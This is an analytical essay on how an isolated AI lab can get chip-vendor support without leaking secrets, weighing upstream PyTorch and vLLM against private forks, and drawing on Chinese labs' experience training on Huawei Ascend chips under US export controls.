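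In March 2024 Microsoft added that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis is still that key material left the secure network by mistake and that the hackers got it from a debugging system. But Microsoft can't show how the key got out and no longer has logs that could prove the hackers copied it. It used to let staff move crash dumps out of production but now prohibits this. The case is weak evidence that crash dumps leak keys, but better evidence that a company with a large security staff can lose track of what has left its isolated network. An AI lab should keep a copy of every file it releases, and keep the logs for years.

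Files sent to a vendor's support team can be stolen, as happened at Okta, which manages logins for other companies. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, reports that an intruder had access to support files from 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October 2023. Some were recordings of browser traffic that contained session tokens, which let anyone holding them act as a logged-in user. The intruder used these tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

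Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because the support system logged a different event when someone opened a file from the "Files" tab rather than the support case. They found the downloads only after a customer, BeyondTrust, sent them a suspicious IP address. In November, Okta admitted that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users (Krebs on Security, 2023). A similar list stolen from a chip maker would show a spy which of a lab's engineers to approach.

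These Okta customers lost control of their data because of Okta's mistakes, however good their own security was. Okta could at least cancel the tokens, but a lab has no way to make a leaked training method useless to someone who has read it.

Support tickets have leaked since then too. In August 2025, attackers used credentials stolen from Drift, a chat tool, to copy data from hundreds of companies' customer databases. They took the text of customers' support cases from the network company Cloudflare, which found 104 of its own access tokens in that text.

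Public software projects can expose a model before its release. In March 2025, Alibaba's engineers submitted code for Qwen3 to Hugging Face's Transformers library about five weeks before the models came out. The public code showed that one version would be a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. Alibaba submitted the code early so that users could run the models on the first day. A lab that asked a public project to fix a bug affecting its secret model could accidentally reveal just as much.

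### Leaked techniques and leaked weights

Apart from memory dumps, support requests mostly expose techniques rather than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the theft of each. A thief can run a model immediately with stolen weights. Using a stolen technique requires enough chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model, but the thief can then use it in every model they train. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who had obtained it before publication could have made every later model they trained more useful.

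A leaked technique is therefore worth a great deal to a rival lab or a state with large clusters, but little to a criminal gang unless the gang can sell it. Its value also fades, because others may discover it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some techniques give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

They don't estimate the harm from any particular theft, but one of their figures allows a rough calculation. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a technique that saves 10 percent of the computing is worth about five weeks of the field's progress, and one that saves half is worth eight months. Most support tickets would reveal less than that, since they concern a single kernel or a network fault. A stolen frontier model would probably save a rival more time than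 all but the best techniques, and its weights can also reveal some of the methods behind it.

A cap on outgoing data protects model weights well but does almost nothing to protect techniques, because twenty lines of code can reveal a technique and take up only about a kilobyte. I would ban memory dumps from support requests without exception, and have reviewers spend their time on code, tensor shapes and traces.

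### Asking with a harmless example

The lab can avoid sending most of its own data by reproducing the fault on an unclassified twin, as Livermore does. The twin is a smaller cluster with the same chips, drivers and libraries. Engineers run a test program on it and collect its logs. NVIDIA gets nearly everything it asks for, but the server names, serial numbers and journal come from a machine with no secrets on it.

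Next, engineers cut the program down to the smallest example that still fails. They replace the weights with random numbers, change the shapes, rename the kernels and delete anything that isn't needed to reproduce the fault. Connected labs often do this too, and You recommends isolating the kernel in a minimal example for difficult memory errors. AI agents can do much of the work by trying thousands of smaller versions overnight and keeping those that still crash.

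A reviewer then decides whether the example can leave. The reviewer has to know the lab's research well enough to recognise a secret in twenty lines, and can't be someone who wrote the example or is waiting for the answer. Automatic scanners can help, but they look for passwords and keys rather than ideas, and Microsoft's investigation found limitations in the company's own. If engineers wrote the example on the classified side, somebody can print it and retype it on the other side so that nothing hidden in the file gets out.

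The lab sends the example from a separate account. NVIDIA requires users to register as developers to report a bug and lets them add logs and code by email, according to its *How to report a bug*. The account shouldn't carry the names of the lab's researchers or projects. RAND's researchers recommend using meaningless codewords for secret projects, including in tickets. But an anonymous developer may wait a long time for an answer, so the lab could arrange for a few people at the vendor to know whose account it is and give it priority. The lab could also give each vendor slightly different false shapes, so that it knows which vendor they came from if some turn up elsewhere.

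No lab has published how long this takes. The figures below are my assumptions, in working days:

| Step | Easy fault | Hard fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce it on the twin | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cut it to a minimal example | 0.5 | 4 |
| Review it for release | 0.5 | 3 |
| Send it and answer the vendor's questions | 0.5 | 4 |
| **Total before the vendor can start on a fix** | **2** | **16** |

If a hard fault stopped all 20,000 chips for 16 days, the idle time would cost about $19 million. Such a stoppage should be rare, because the lab can usually go back to the last version that worked and keep training while it waits for help. The lab can also approve some simple messages in advance, such as an error code with the chip model and driver version, which reveals very little. Staff could then send such a message within the hour.

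### Faults the twin can't reproduce

The twin doesn't help if the fault is in one particular chip, because that chip is on the classified side. You notes that hardware errors don't trigger a crash dump, so there wouldn't be one to use either. The lab can copy out the error code and a few readings by hand, if the vendor has agreed to accept them.

The twin can miss software faults that appear only at full scale, depend on exact timing, or depend on particular numbers that random weights don't contain.

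Changing the shapes can also hide a fault. You describes a vLLM kernel that marks each word's position by rotating numbers used in attention. Its author had assumed that every model rotates all of them. GLM-4.5V, an open-weight Chinese model, rotates only some, so the kernel read memory it shouldn't have and crashed. An engineer who disguised the model by setting the total and rotated dimensions to the same round number would have made the crash disappear. Keeping them different would have preserved the fault but revealed something about the model's design. The original error message also pointed to the wrong kernel, one that passes data between chips, so a ticket based on it could have misled the vendor.

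To diagnose a fault without exporting its own data, the lab can import the vendor's tools. The vendor supplies a test script or a special version of the driver, the lab checks it like any other import and runs it, and staff send back only "yes" or "no". Twenty well-chosen answers can identify one cause among a million while releasing just 20 bits of information. But if each exchange takes a working day, twenty will take about a month.

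When that is too slow, the lab needs its cleared engineer. You describes a setting that freezes the GPU at the moment of the error with its memory intact, so the engineer can examine it without a dump file. The job stays stopped in the meantime, which costs $50,000 an hour on a cluster of 20,000 chips.

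## Following upstream or keeping a private fork

When a public project fixes a bug, an isolated lab still has to get the fix into its own copy of the code. This is easy if the lab runs the public version unchanged. If its engineers have edited the same files, they have to combine the two sets of changes, which takes more work the longer they have gone without updating.

The lab can choose among three policies. It can take every upstream release and reapply its own changes each time. It can use a tested baseline, a version it checks thoroughly and keeps for several months, adding only urgent fixes. Or it can keep a private fork, where it stops merging upstream releases, develops its own version and copies over only the fixes it wants.

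The chip maker can do much of the testing for a baseline. NERSC, the computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, builds its PyTorch images on NVIDIA's monthly containers. AMD makes a PyTorch container specifically for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland.

### Why a fork gets harder to update

The most visible problem is conflicting edits, where the lab and upstream have changed the same lines. Pan, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?*, counted them in Microsoft's Edge browser, a fork of Google's open-source Chromium with more than 500 developers. In eight weeks of 2020, Microsoft merged 15,755 Chromium commits in 337 batches, about six a day. Even at that frequency, four in five batches caused conflicts, in 2,063 files altogether, or 0.13 files per upstream commit. However, more than a quarter of the conflicts in C++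 files involved only a line or two on each side.

Code can also merge without a conflict and then fail because upstream has changed an interface. If upstream renames a function, a lab's code that calls the old name no longer compiles. *Can Pre-trained Language Models be Used to Resolve Textual and Semantic Merge Conflicts?* (2021) calls it tedious and error-prone to search thousands of Chromium commits for the cause of such a failure. A subtler change came in PyTorch 2.14, which tightened the rules for splitting arrays across chips. Code that used to satisfy a rule by accident may now have to move data between chips first.

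Security fixes become harder to apply because upstream writes them for its newest code. *BackportBench* (2025) notes that projects often fix only the latest branch, which leaves users of older ones to backport (adapt) the fix themselves. Those users may also not realise they need it. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,820 active forks on GitHub. They checked 153 cases in which one copy of a project had a security fix that a related copy seemed to lack, and judged 83 of the related copies probably vulnerable to a known flaw. Their software had flagged these cases as suspicious, so the share of vulnerable copies among all forks is surely lower.

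New chips add the most work to maintaining a private fork. PyTorch first supported Rubin in version 2.14, so a lab with a fork of 2.13 would have to write its own support or copy PyTorch's, along with any other changes that code depends on.

### Falling 10,000 commits behind

PyTorch's contributors made 2,995 commits in the roughly eight weeks before version 2.14, or about 54 a day. At that rate, a fork that went six months without merging upstream changes would fall nearly 10,000 commits behind. If it conflicted with upstream as often as Microsoft's browser did with its own upstream, catching up would mean resolving conflicts in about 1,300 files.

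A lab probably changes less of PyTorch than Microsoft changed of Chromium, so the estimate below uses a low and a high conflict rate. All values except the commit rate and the high conflict rate are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Upstream commits | 54 a day, or about 19,700 a year |
| Conflicting files per upstream commit | 0.03 (few private changes) or 0.13 (Microsoft's rate) |
| Work per conflicting file, including repairs to the build | 2 hours |
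| Testing each release | Four people for a week |
| One engineer's working time | 1,600 hours a year |
| Commits that a private fork copies across | 1 in 20, at 4 hours each |
| Commits that it replaces with its own work | 3 in 20, at four commits per engineer per week |

The two hours could be too low. *Rover* (2026) cites a study in which three-quarters of merges with conflicts took 1.77 hours or less to resolve, but the slowest took about 530 days.

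| | Every release (six a year) | Tested baseline (three a year) | Private fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers for PyTorch | 1.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 3.5 | 2.5 for copied fixes, about 17 if it also replaces what it misses |
| Average age of upstream's code, with two-week approval | 45 days | 75 days | Rises by a day every day |
| Speed | New kernels arrive soonest | New kernels arrive up to four months later, unless the lab copies them early | Depends on what the lab writes or copies |
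| Security fixes | Usually apply as they are | Often need small changes | Need more changes each year |
| New outside code to check | All of it | All of it, in fewer batches | Only what the lab copies |

Taking every second release saves little labour. The lab tests three times a year instead of six, but it still has to merge the same commits. A lab that also modifies vLLM would need about twice as many people, since vLLM changes slightly faster than PyTorch.

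Lost speed can easily cost more than the engineers do. Seventeen engineers at $500,000 each would cost $8.5 million a year. Running 20,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour costs about $438 million a year, so a fork 2 percent slower than upstream would waste about $8.8 million. A team whose private kernels made training 2 percent faster would save enough to cover its own pay.

A private fork is more secure in one way, because the lab imports much less new code and an attacker has fewer chances to slip in something malicious. But the fork keeps any flaws that were in upstream's code when the lab forked it, including those that upstream later fixes in public.

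### Forks at Google, Meta and DeepSeek

Jake Edge's *Moving Google toward the mainline* (2021) reports on a talk by two Google engineers about the Linux kernel that ran most machines in the company's data centres. The kernel was an older public version with about 9,000 of Google's own patches added. About every two years, developers moved the patches to a newer version, often returning to code they hadn't looked at for a year or more. If something then broke, the cause could be anywhere in two years of changes. Between moves, Google missed upstream's bug fixes unless somebody found them and copied them by hand. The number of patches grew each time, so the next move took longer.

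Google's remedy was a second kernel, Icebreaker, meant to follow every major public release. By October 2021 it was one release behind. Its developers had dropped about 30 patches because upstream had accepted them, and had also dropped 12 groups that Google had been copying back from newer kernels. That was a small start on the 9,000 patches, and Google wasn't yet running Icebreaker in production. One of the engineers warned that Icebreaker would turn into another version of the old kernel unless Google kept getting its features accepted upstream.

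Google follows upstream closely elsewhere too. *Chrome OS* (Levin and Barnes, 2021) describes a "continuous rebase" that keeps ChromeOS's patches working with the latest test version of Linux. Android's guidance for kernel contributors calls developing patches outside the public project "LESS GOOD" than sending them upstream.

Meta spent years moving off its fork of WebRTC, a library for video calls. Its paper *Rsys* (2020) already cites the time needed to keep the fork updated as a problem. *Escaping the Fork* (2026) explains that engineers built the old and new versions into the same apps to compare them on real users. They wrote more than 10,000 lines of connecting code and modified hundreds of thousands of other lines. Moving to the upstream version cut processor use by up to 10 percent and fixed security holes. These are Meta's best results, and an AI framework might gain less, but they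 show that a fork made for performance can end up slower than the public version.

Meta also retired its fork of FFmpeg, a video-processing tool, after working with FFmpeg's developers to add the two features it still needed. Meta kept private patches for its own video chip. Outsiders don't have the chip, so they couldn't test the patches. The chip connects through FFmpeg's standard interfaces, which makes the patches easier to update for new FFmpeg versions.

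An isolated lab can't send its secret methods upstream, but it can keep them in separate packages instead of editing upstream's files. For example, since version 2.14, a separate package can register a new communication system with PyTorch, which used to require editing PyTorch itself. The lab could also copy Meta's practice of giving each private change its own branch and a responsible team. Branches without secrets could stay on the unclassified side, where engineers can ask upstream's developers about merge conflicts. Only the secret branches would need merging on the classified side.

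DeepSeek is the best example in favor of keeping a private fork. By April 2025, it was running its models on an engine based on a version of vLLM more than a year old, and it credited vLLM with helping it deploy them quickly. The fork clearly didn't stop DeepSeek from competing, but the company gave the engine's divergence from vLLM as one reason it couldn't simply publish the engine.

The speed advantage of such an engine can be small, as with the 6 percent gap between DeepSeek's current engine and public vLLM. vLLM's developers report that a company using their public engine ranked first among 12 providers for speed on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. A fork therefore makes the most sense for kernels and for the engine that serves the lab's own model, where a few percent more speed is worth millions of dollars, and much less sense for the rest of PyTorch.

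### Livermore's change of PyTorch builds

Livermore has changed its advice about this. In September 2025, LLNL's quickstart guide told users of its AMD machines, including El Capitan, to install PyTorch builds made at the laboratory. It offered version 2.8.0 for one version of Python and listed a second build as "Coming soon!" By default, the laboratory's builds used a plug-in that PyTorch needs to perform well across Livermore's network.

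By June 2026, LLNL's quickstart recommended the PyTorch project's public builds instead, using version 2.12 in its example. The guide gives no reason for the change. LLNL probably switched because the public builds had become good enough, since the guide says they can perform well on these machines with the right settings. Making a build for every combination of Python, PyTorch and ROCm also takes staff time. Users now have to do some of that work by loading the network plug-in themselves.

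Livermore's pages are inconsistent, though. In June 2026, another LLNL page still listed the laboratory's own builds as the recommended path for most users, with a note that the laboratory provided only a limited set of versions. That page may have been out of date. For machines without GPUs, LLNL's *PyTorch CPU Systems Quickstart Guide* recommends stored copies of public builds.

If the quickstart reflects current practice, public software can run well on unusual chips at a site with a classified network, and in-house builds may be needed only until upstream supports those chips. But Livermore was compiling PyTorch for its machines, which takes far less work than maintaining a fork with its own features.

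### Whether AI agents make a fork cheap

AI coding agents can now do much of the work counted in the staffing estimate, so a private fork might no longer need 17 engineers. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at NVIDIA in which agents wrote a framework modelled on PyTorch in about two months. People set the goals but didn't review individual changes. One of the agents' kernels ran 6.3 times as fast as PyTorch's version. Their attention kernel was 1.54 times as fast on one workload but 0.67 times as fast on another.

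The whole framework was much less impressive than its best kernels. It trained three small models successfully but took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as PyTorch, partly because a safety lock made calculations wait for one another. In one case, the program reused memory it hadn't cleared, and training went wrong only after many steps. Xu and colleagues advise against using the framework in production. They published in January 2026, and newer agents would probably do better. But the agents in the study relied on PyTorch to check their results, and a fork that had diverged from PyTorch would have no such reference for its new features.

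Agents are better suited to backporting fixes than to writing new ones, because the original fix shows them what the result should do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers find and repair kernel bugs, calls backporting the one kernel repair task with robust automation. One tool correctly adapted 75 percent of 350 Linux patches. Models repaired at most 6 percent of 80 hard kernel crashes when they had no fix to copy. Current models may do much better, but a private fork will still have more bugs without an existing fix, because upstream developers don't fix code that only the lab has.

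Merging is also getting easier to automate. *LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (2026) notes that the vast majority of conflicts don't require any new code. In *Merge-Bench*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) tested models on 7,938 real conflicts, and the best resolved just under 60 percent. That figure understates what agents can do today, because the models dated from 2025, saw at most 20 lines on either side of each conflict, and got credit only for matching the original developer's solution. Schesch and Ernst also trained a small model for four days on a single H200 chip, and it beat three commercial models at merging Java code. An isolated lab could train a similar model on its own merge history.

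The lab still has to compile and test whatever the agents produce. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a language model acting as judge accepted four of the five solutions that failed an automatic check of the code's structure. Meta is training agents to resolve most of its WebRTC conflicts but expects to leave the most complex changes to engineers.

Easier merging cuts the work by the same proportion whether a lab follows upstream or keeps a fork. If agents did nine-tenths of the merging, a lab with few private changes would need less than one engineer to stay current with PyTorch. A lab with a fork would free up more engineers, but its fork would still lack several things that agents can't write.

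Upstream code can draw on information that only the vendor has. Employees of NVIDIA, Intel and Apple contribute code to PyTorch for their companies' chips, and they can consult colleagues and internal documents. An agent on an isolated network can learn a good deal by running experiments on a chip, but only after the chip arrives. If the lab wants its software ready by then, it needs upstream's code or the vendor's documentation.

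A fork also needs its own testing. vLLM's automated tests took 13 million minutes of machine time in June 2026, or about 300 machines running around the clock. According to Luu, partners donate millions of dollars' worth of hardware a year for these tests. A lab with one kind of chip and one family of models needs only a fraction of the tests, but it has to supply the machines itself. When vLLM's nightly tests turn up a new failure, an AI bot looks for the change that caused it and identifies the right one about 70 percent of the time, but it can't find a fault that no test triggers.

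Outside users find many of those faults. *Code forking in open-source software* (2010) describes DrProject, a fork of the project-management tool Trac. DrProject's leaders got software that was easier to use and maintain, but they lost Trac's community of developers and had fewer users to find bugs. Users found two serious faults in vLLM 0.20.0 within days of its release. In a private fork, a similar fault might first appear during the lab's own training run.

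## What Chinese labs show about losing vendor support

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese labs have had to train models with limited access to NVIDIA's best products. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of how a capable lab copes with losing its chip vendor. The test is imperfect because the controls restricted chips more than support, and the labs stayed connected to the internet.

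### The rules in late 2026

The controls limit chips by performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), US officials decide case by case whether to license sales to China of chips that perform about as well as NVIDIA's H200. The seller must certify, among other things, that it will ship no more than half as many of these chips to China as to US customers. Officials still refuse licenses for faster chips by default, including NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

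Most of the permitted chips have not arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on US technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. NVIDIA said that month it had stopped shipping the licensed chips.

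Chinese companies could also rent overseas NVIDIA chips they couldn't legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A US rule restricted this from 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in its calculations, and 12 million units is about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

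The new rule also covers software and technology associated with the chips. But US export regulations generally exclude published software and research, so Chinese labs can still download PyTorch, read its bug reports and send in changes. They can also read papers on training methods and hire engineers who learned CUDA elsewhere.

The controls also haven't kept out all the restricted chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of them reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips.

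### Which support the labs lost

A Chinese lab's access to official support depends on how it got its chips. Holland & Knight (2026) quote US guidance from May that data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules don't have to stop "servicing" their advanced chips. NVIDIA said in 2025 that it supports only authorised products. Someone with smuggled chips can still download a driver but can't get NVIDIA's help if it crashes.

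Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing NVIDIA's banned AI chips. One repaired up to 500 a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. These companies can replace NVIDIA's warranty service, but they can't write signed firmware.

DeepSeek seems to have had much more than informal help. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* relays a claim by the chairman of a US House committee that NVIDIA gave DeepSeek extensive technical help with V3, its December 2024 model. DeepSeek itself gave up some of that help with V4. Firstpost, citing Reuters, reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese suppliers several weeks to tune their software for the model before its release, but did not do the same for NVIDIA or AMD.

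### DeepSeek's failed training run in 2025

DeepSeek's first reported attempt to train a large model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed even with Huawei's engineers on site. The main account is Olcott and Wu (2025), *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*, an August *Financial Times* article that cites three people familiar with the matter. It reports that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Ascend after the company released its R1 model that January, but that DeepSeek had persistent technical problems. The Decoder's summary of the article, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, adds that the team never completed a successful training run of the next model, R2. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA's chips for training and kept Ascend for running the model.

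R2's delay has another possible explanation. In June TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) had relayed a report by The Information that NVIDIA's H20 chips were scarce and that DeepSeek's chief executive was dissatisfied with the model's performance. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and both could be true. Neither company has published technical details of the failure, so outsiders can't tell whether the chips, the links between them or the software caused it.

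Huawei gave DeepSeek plenty of support, so the failed run is poor evidence about what happens without a vendor's help. It is better evidence that a vendor's engineers can't quickly make an immature platform work. DeepSeek had at most seven months between R1's release and the *Financial Times* article, whereas Livermore took about five years to prepare for AMD's chips, even with AMD's close help.

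### Models trained and served on Chinese chips

Huawei has trained its own large models on Ascend, and in 2025 it reported the scale and efficiency of that training. Efficiency is usually measured by model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Huawei designed the chips and had an interest in showing that they worked, but its reports show that large training runs on Ascend were possible by the time of DeepSeek's failure, at least for Huawei.

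Labs outside Huawei have done less training on its chips. Zhipu, a Chinese AI start-up, said it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips, according to an AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Huawei says its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, but DeepSeek hasn't said which chips it trained V4 on, according to Baptista of Reuters. A US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used smuggled NVIDIA Blackwell chips. NVIDIA called such smuggling "farfetched".

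*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the most detailed efficiency figures from outside Huawei. The team continued training V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips to improve it at operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes what is probably the same project and says the cluster had 1,000 chips.

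| Model | Work done on Ascend | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters | Full training on 13.2 trillion tokens | 8,192 | Over 50 percent |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | Full training | About 6,000 | 30 percent |
| Zhipu's image generator | Full training | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSeek's V4-Flash, 284 billion | Part of training, according to Huawei | Not stated | Not stated |
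| DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | Further training by the Shenzhen institute | Probably 1,000 | 34 percent |

Further training takes far less computing than building the model did. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 10²⁵ operations. A thousand 910C chips, each with a peak of about 750 trillion operations a second, would need 14 months to repeat it at the Shenzhen team's efficiency. Ten thousand chips could do it in about six weeks at the same efficiency, but larger clusters are usually less efficient and fail more often.

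Running a finished model on Ascend is easier, but it still took a lot of repair work in mid-2026. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes serving two versions of V4-Flash on one machine with 16 Ascend chips, which required twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend, the plug-in that connects vLLM to Huawei's chips. One bug silently corrupted the model's output, but only when the model was split into successive stages on different chips. The plug-in's reference set-up used a single stage, so it had never run that code. Yu also had to turn off several features meant to increase speed, and set the service to restart automatically after device faults. With these changes, the model matched or beat its reference scores.

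A harder test may come in 2027, if DeepSeek trains its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to industry sources quoted in a Chinese newspaper.

### The engineering that replaced vendor help

DeepSeek first became known for low-level programming on NVIDIA chips. It trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which NVIDIA made to comply with the export rules of the time. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and wrote parts of that code in PTX, a language one level above the chip's machine code. This work made up for the weaker chip, and if the House chairman is right, NVIDIA helped DeepSeek do it.

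In early 2025 DeepSeek published DeepEP, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models. DeepEP used an instruction in a way that NVIDIA's documentation didn't cover. DeepSeek's engineers had tested this use on Hopper chips and found that it was faster and gave correct results, and they included a switch to turn it off on other chips. A lab can therefore learn some of what a vendor hasn't documented by testing the chip, but it has to repeat the tests for each new generation.

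For V4, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS library with its own DeepGEMM, because cuBLAS couldn't guarantee that a token would get the same result regardless of its position in the batch. DeepSeek also made its training calculations repeatable, which helps trace faulty chips. An isolated lab would want both changes even if it kept NVIDIA's full support.

Moving to Ascend meant replacing CUDA with CANN, Huawei's equivalent. CANN includes the compiler, the library of operations and HCCL, which does the job of NVIDIA's NCCL. The Shenzhen team began with a public training recipe that achieved an MFU of 11.67 percent. Communication took up 52 percent of the chips' working time. Of the rest, about a quarter went to V4's unusual form of attention, which left the arithmetic units mostly idle while the chip moved data. The team changed how it divided the model among chips, combined kernels and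 built an AI agent to tune them. These changes raised MFU to 34.22 percent.

Huawei also began to let outsiders work on CANN. In August 2025 it announced that it would make the software open source, and it later set a deadline of the end of that year. The compiler would stay closed, but its interfaces would be open. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for several projects, including DeepGEMM, DeepEP and TileLang, a language for writing kernels. In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other users may now need to make fewer repairs of their own.

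### Fewer chips, weaker chips and weaker support

*DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's own report, estimates that the model's reasoning trails the best released models by about three to six months. This gap isn't a reliable measure of the effect of losing NVIDIA as a vendor, because DeepSeek may have trained V4 largely on NVIDIA's chips, and the gap also reflects differences in money, data and research.

The evidence is better at separating the effects of software and hardware on a single job:

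| Effect | Best available comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker software | The Shenzhen team's speed before and after tuning, on the same chips | 2.9 times |
| Weaker chips | Peak 16-bit speed of Huawei's 910C and NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 | About 3 times |
| Fewer chips | No reliable count of the chips each lab can use | Unknown |

The software figure is the most useful for an isolated lab, because the hardware stayed the same. A thousand chips running the public recipe did as much work as about 340 running the tuned one. But some of that loss came from V4's new design, and a first attempt on NVIDIA's chips would have lost some speed too. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the speed lost to missing vendor support in this case.

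The tuning also achieved most of the performance gain available from software. By a similar estimate, V3's training used about 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak, close to the Shenzhen team's result on Ascend. The comparison is rough because V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which the H800 can do twice as fast. Still, it suggests that a well-tuned Ascend cluster is limited mainly by its chips. Huawei's newer 950PR outperforms NVIDIA's H20 but trails the H200, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race*.

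If better methods keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a lab that lost a factor of 2.9 and never recovered it would be about a year behind. DeepSeek's estimated gap is at most half that. Either it avoided most of the loss by training on NVIDIA's chips, or its engineers recovered the loss through tuning.

### How far the comparison holds for an isolated lab

Chinese labs lost some of their vendor's support, and their engineers used the internet to replace it. An air-gapped lab could keep its vendor's support, but it would lose that internet connection.

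| | Chinese lab under export controls | Isolated US lab |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's newest chips | Only by smuggling, or by renting below the limit | Yes |
| New open-source versions | On the day of release | After import and approval |
| Vendor's engineers | Huawei's on site, NVIDIA's for some lawful purchases | Those with clearance |
| Faults that other users find | Can read about them and ask questions | Can read about them, but questions need review |
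| Repairs | Vendor or independent workshop | Replacement, with the faulty part destroyed |

The comparison between Chinese labs and an air-gapped lab holds best for kernels and communication code. Strong engineers can write their own if they have the chips, the documentation and time to experiment, and none of that requires a permanent internet connection. An isolated lab using NVIDIA's chips would also start with a mature platform, so it should have an easier time than DeepSeek had with Ascend in 2025.

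It fails for most of the improvement since then, which came from companies sharing code. The Shenzhen team started from a model and training recipe that others had published. Yu could repair vLLM-Ascend because its source was public. Shan and Patel argue that neither Huawei nor DeepSeek could have succeeded alone, since Huawei had no frontier lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek couldn't buy enough computing. DeepSeek could publish its Ascend kernels for Huawei and thousands of other engineers to test. A lab that isolates itself to keep its kernels secret would have to rely on its own staff to find the bugs in them.
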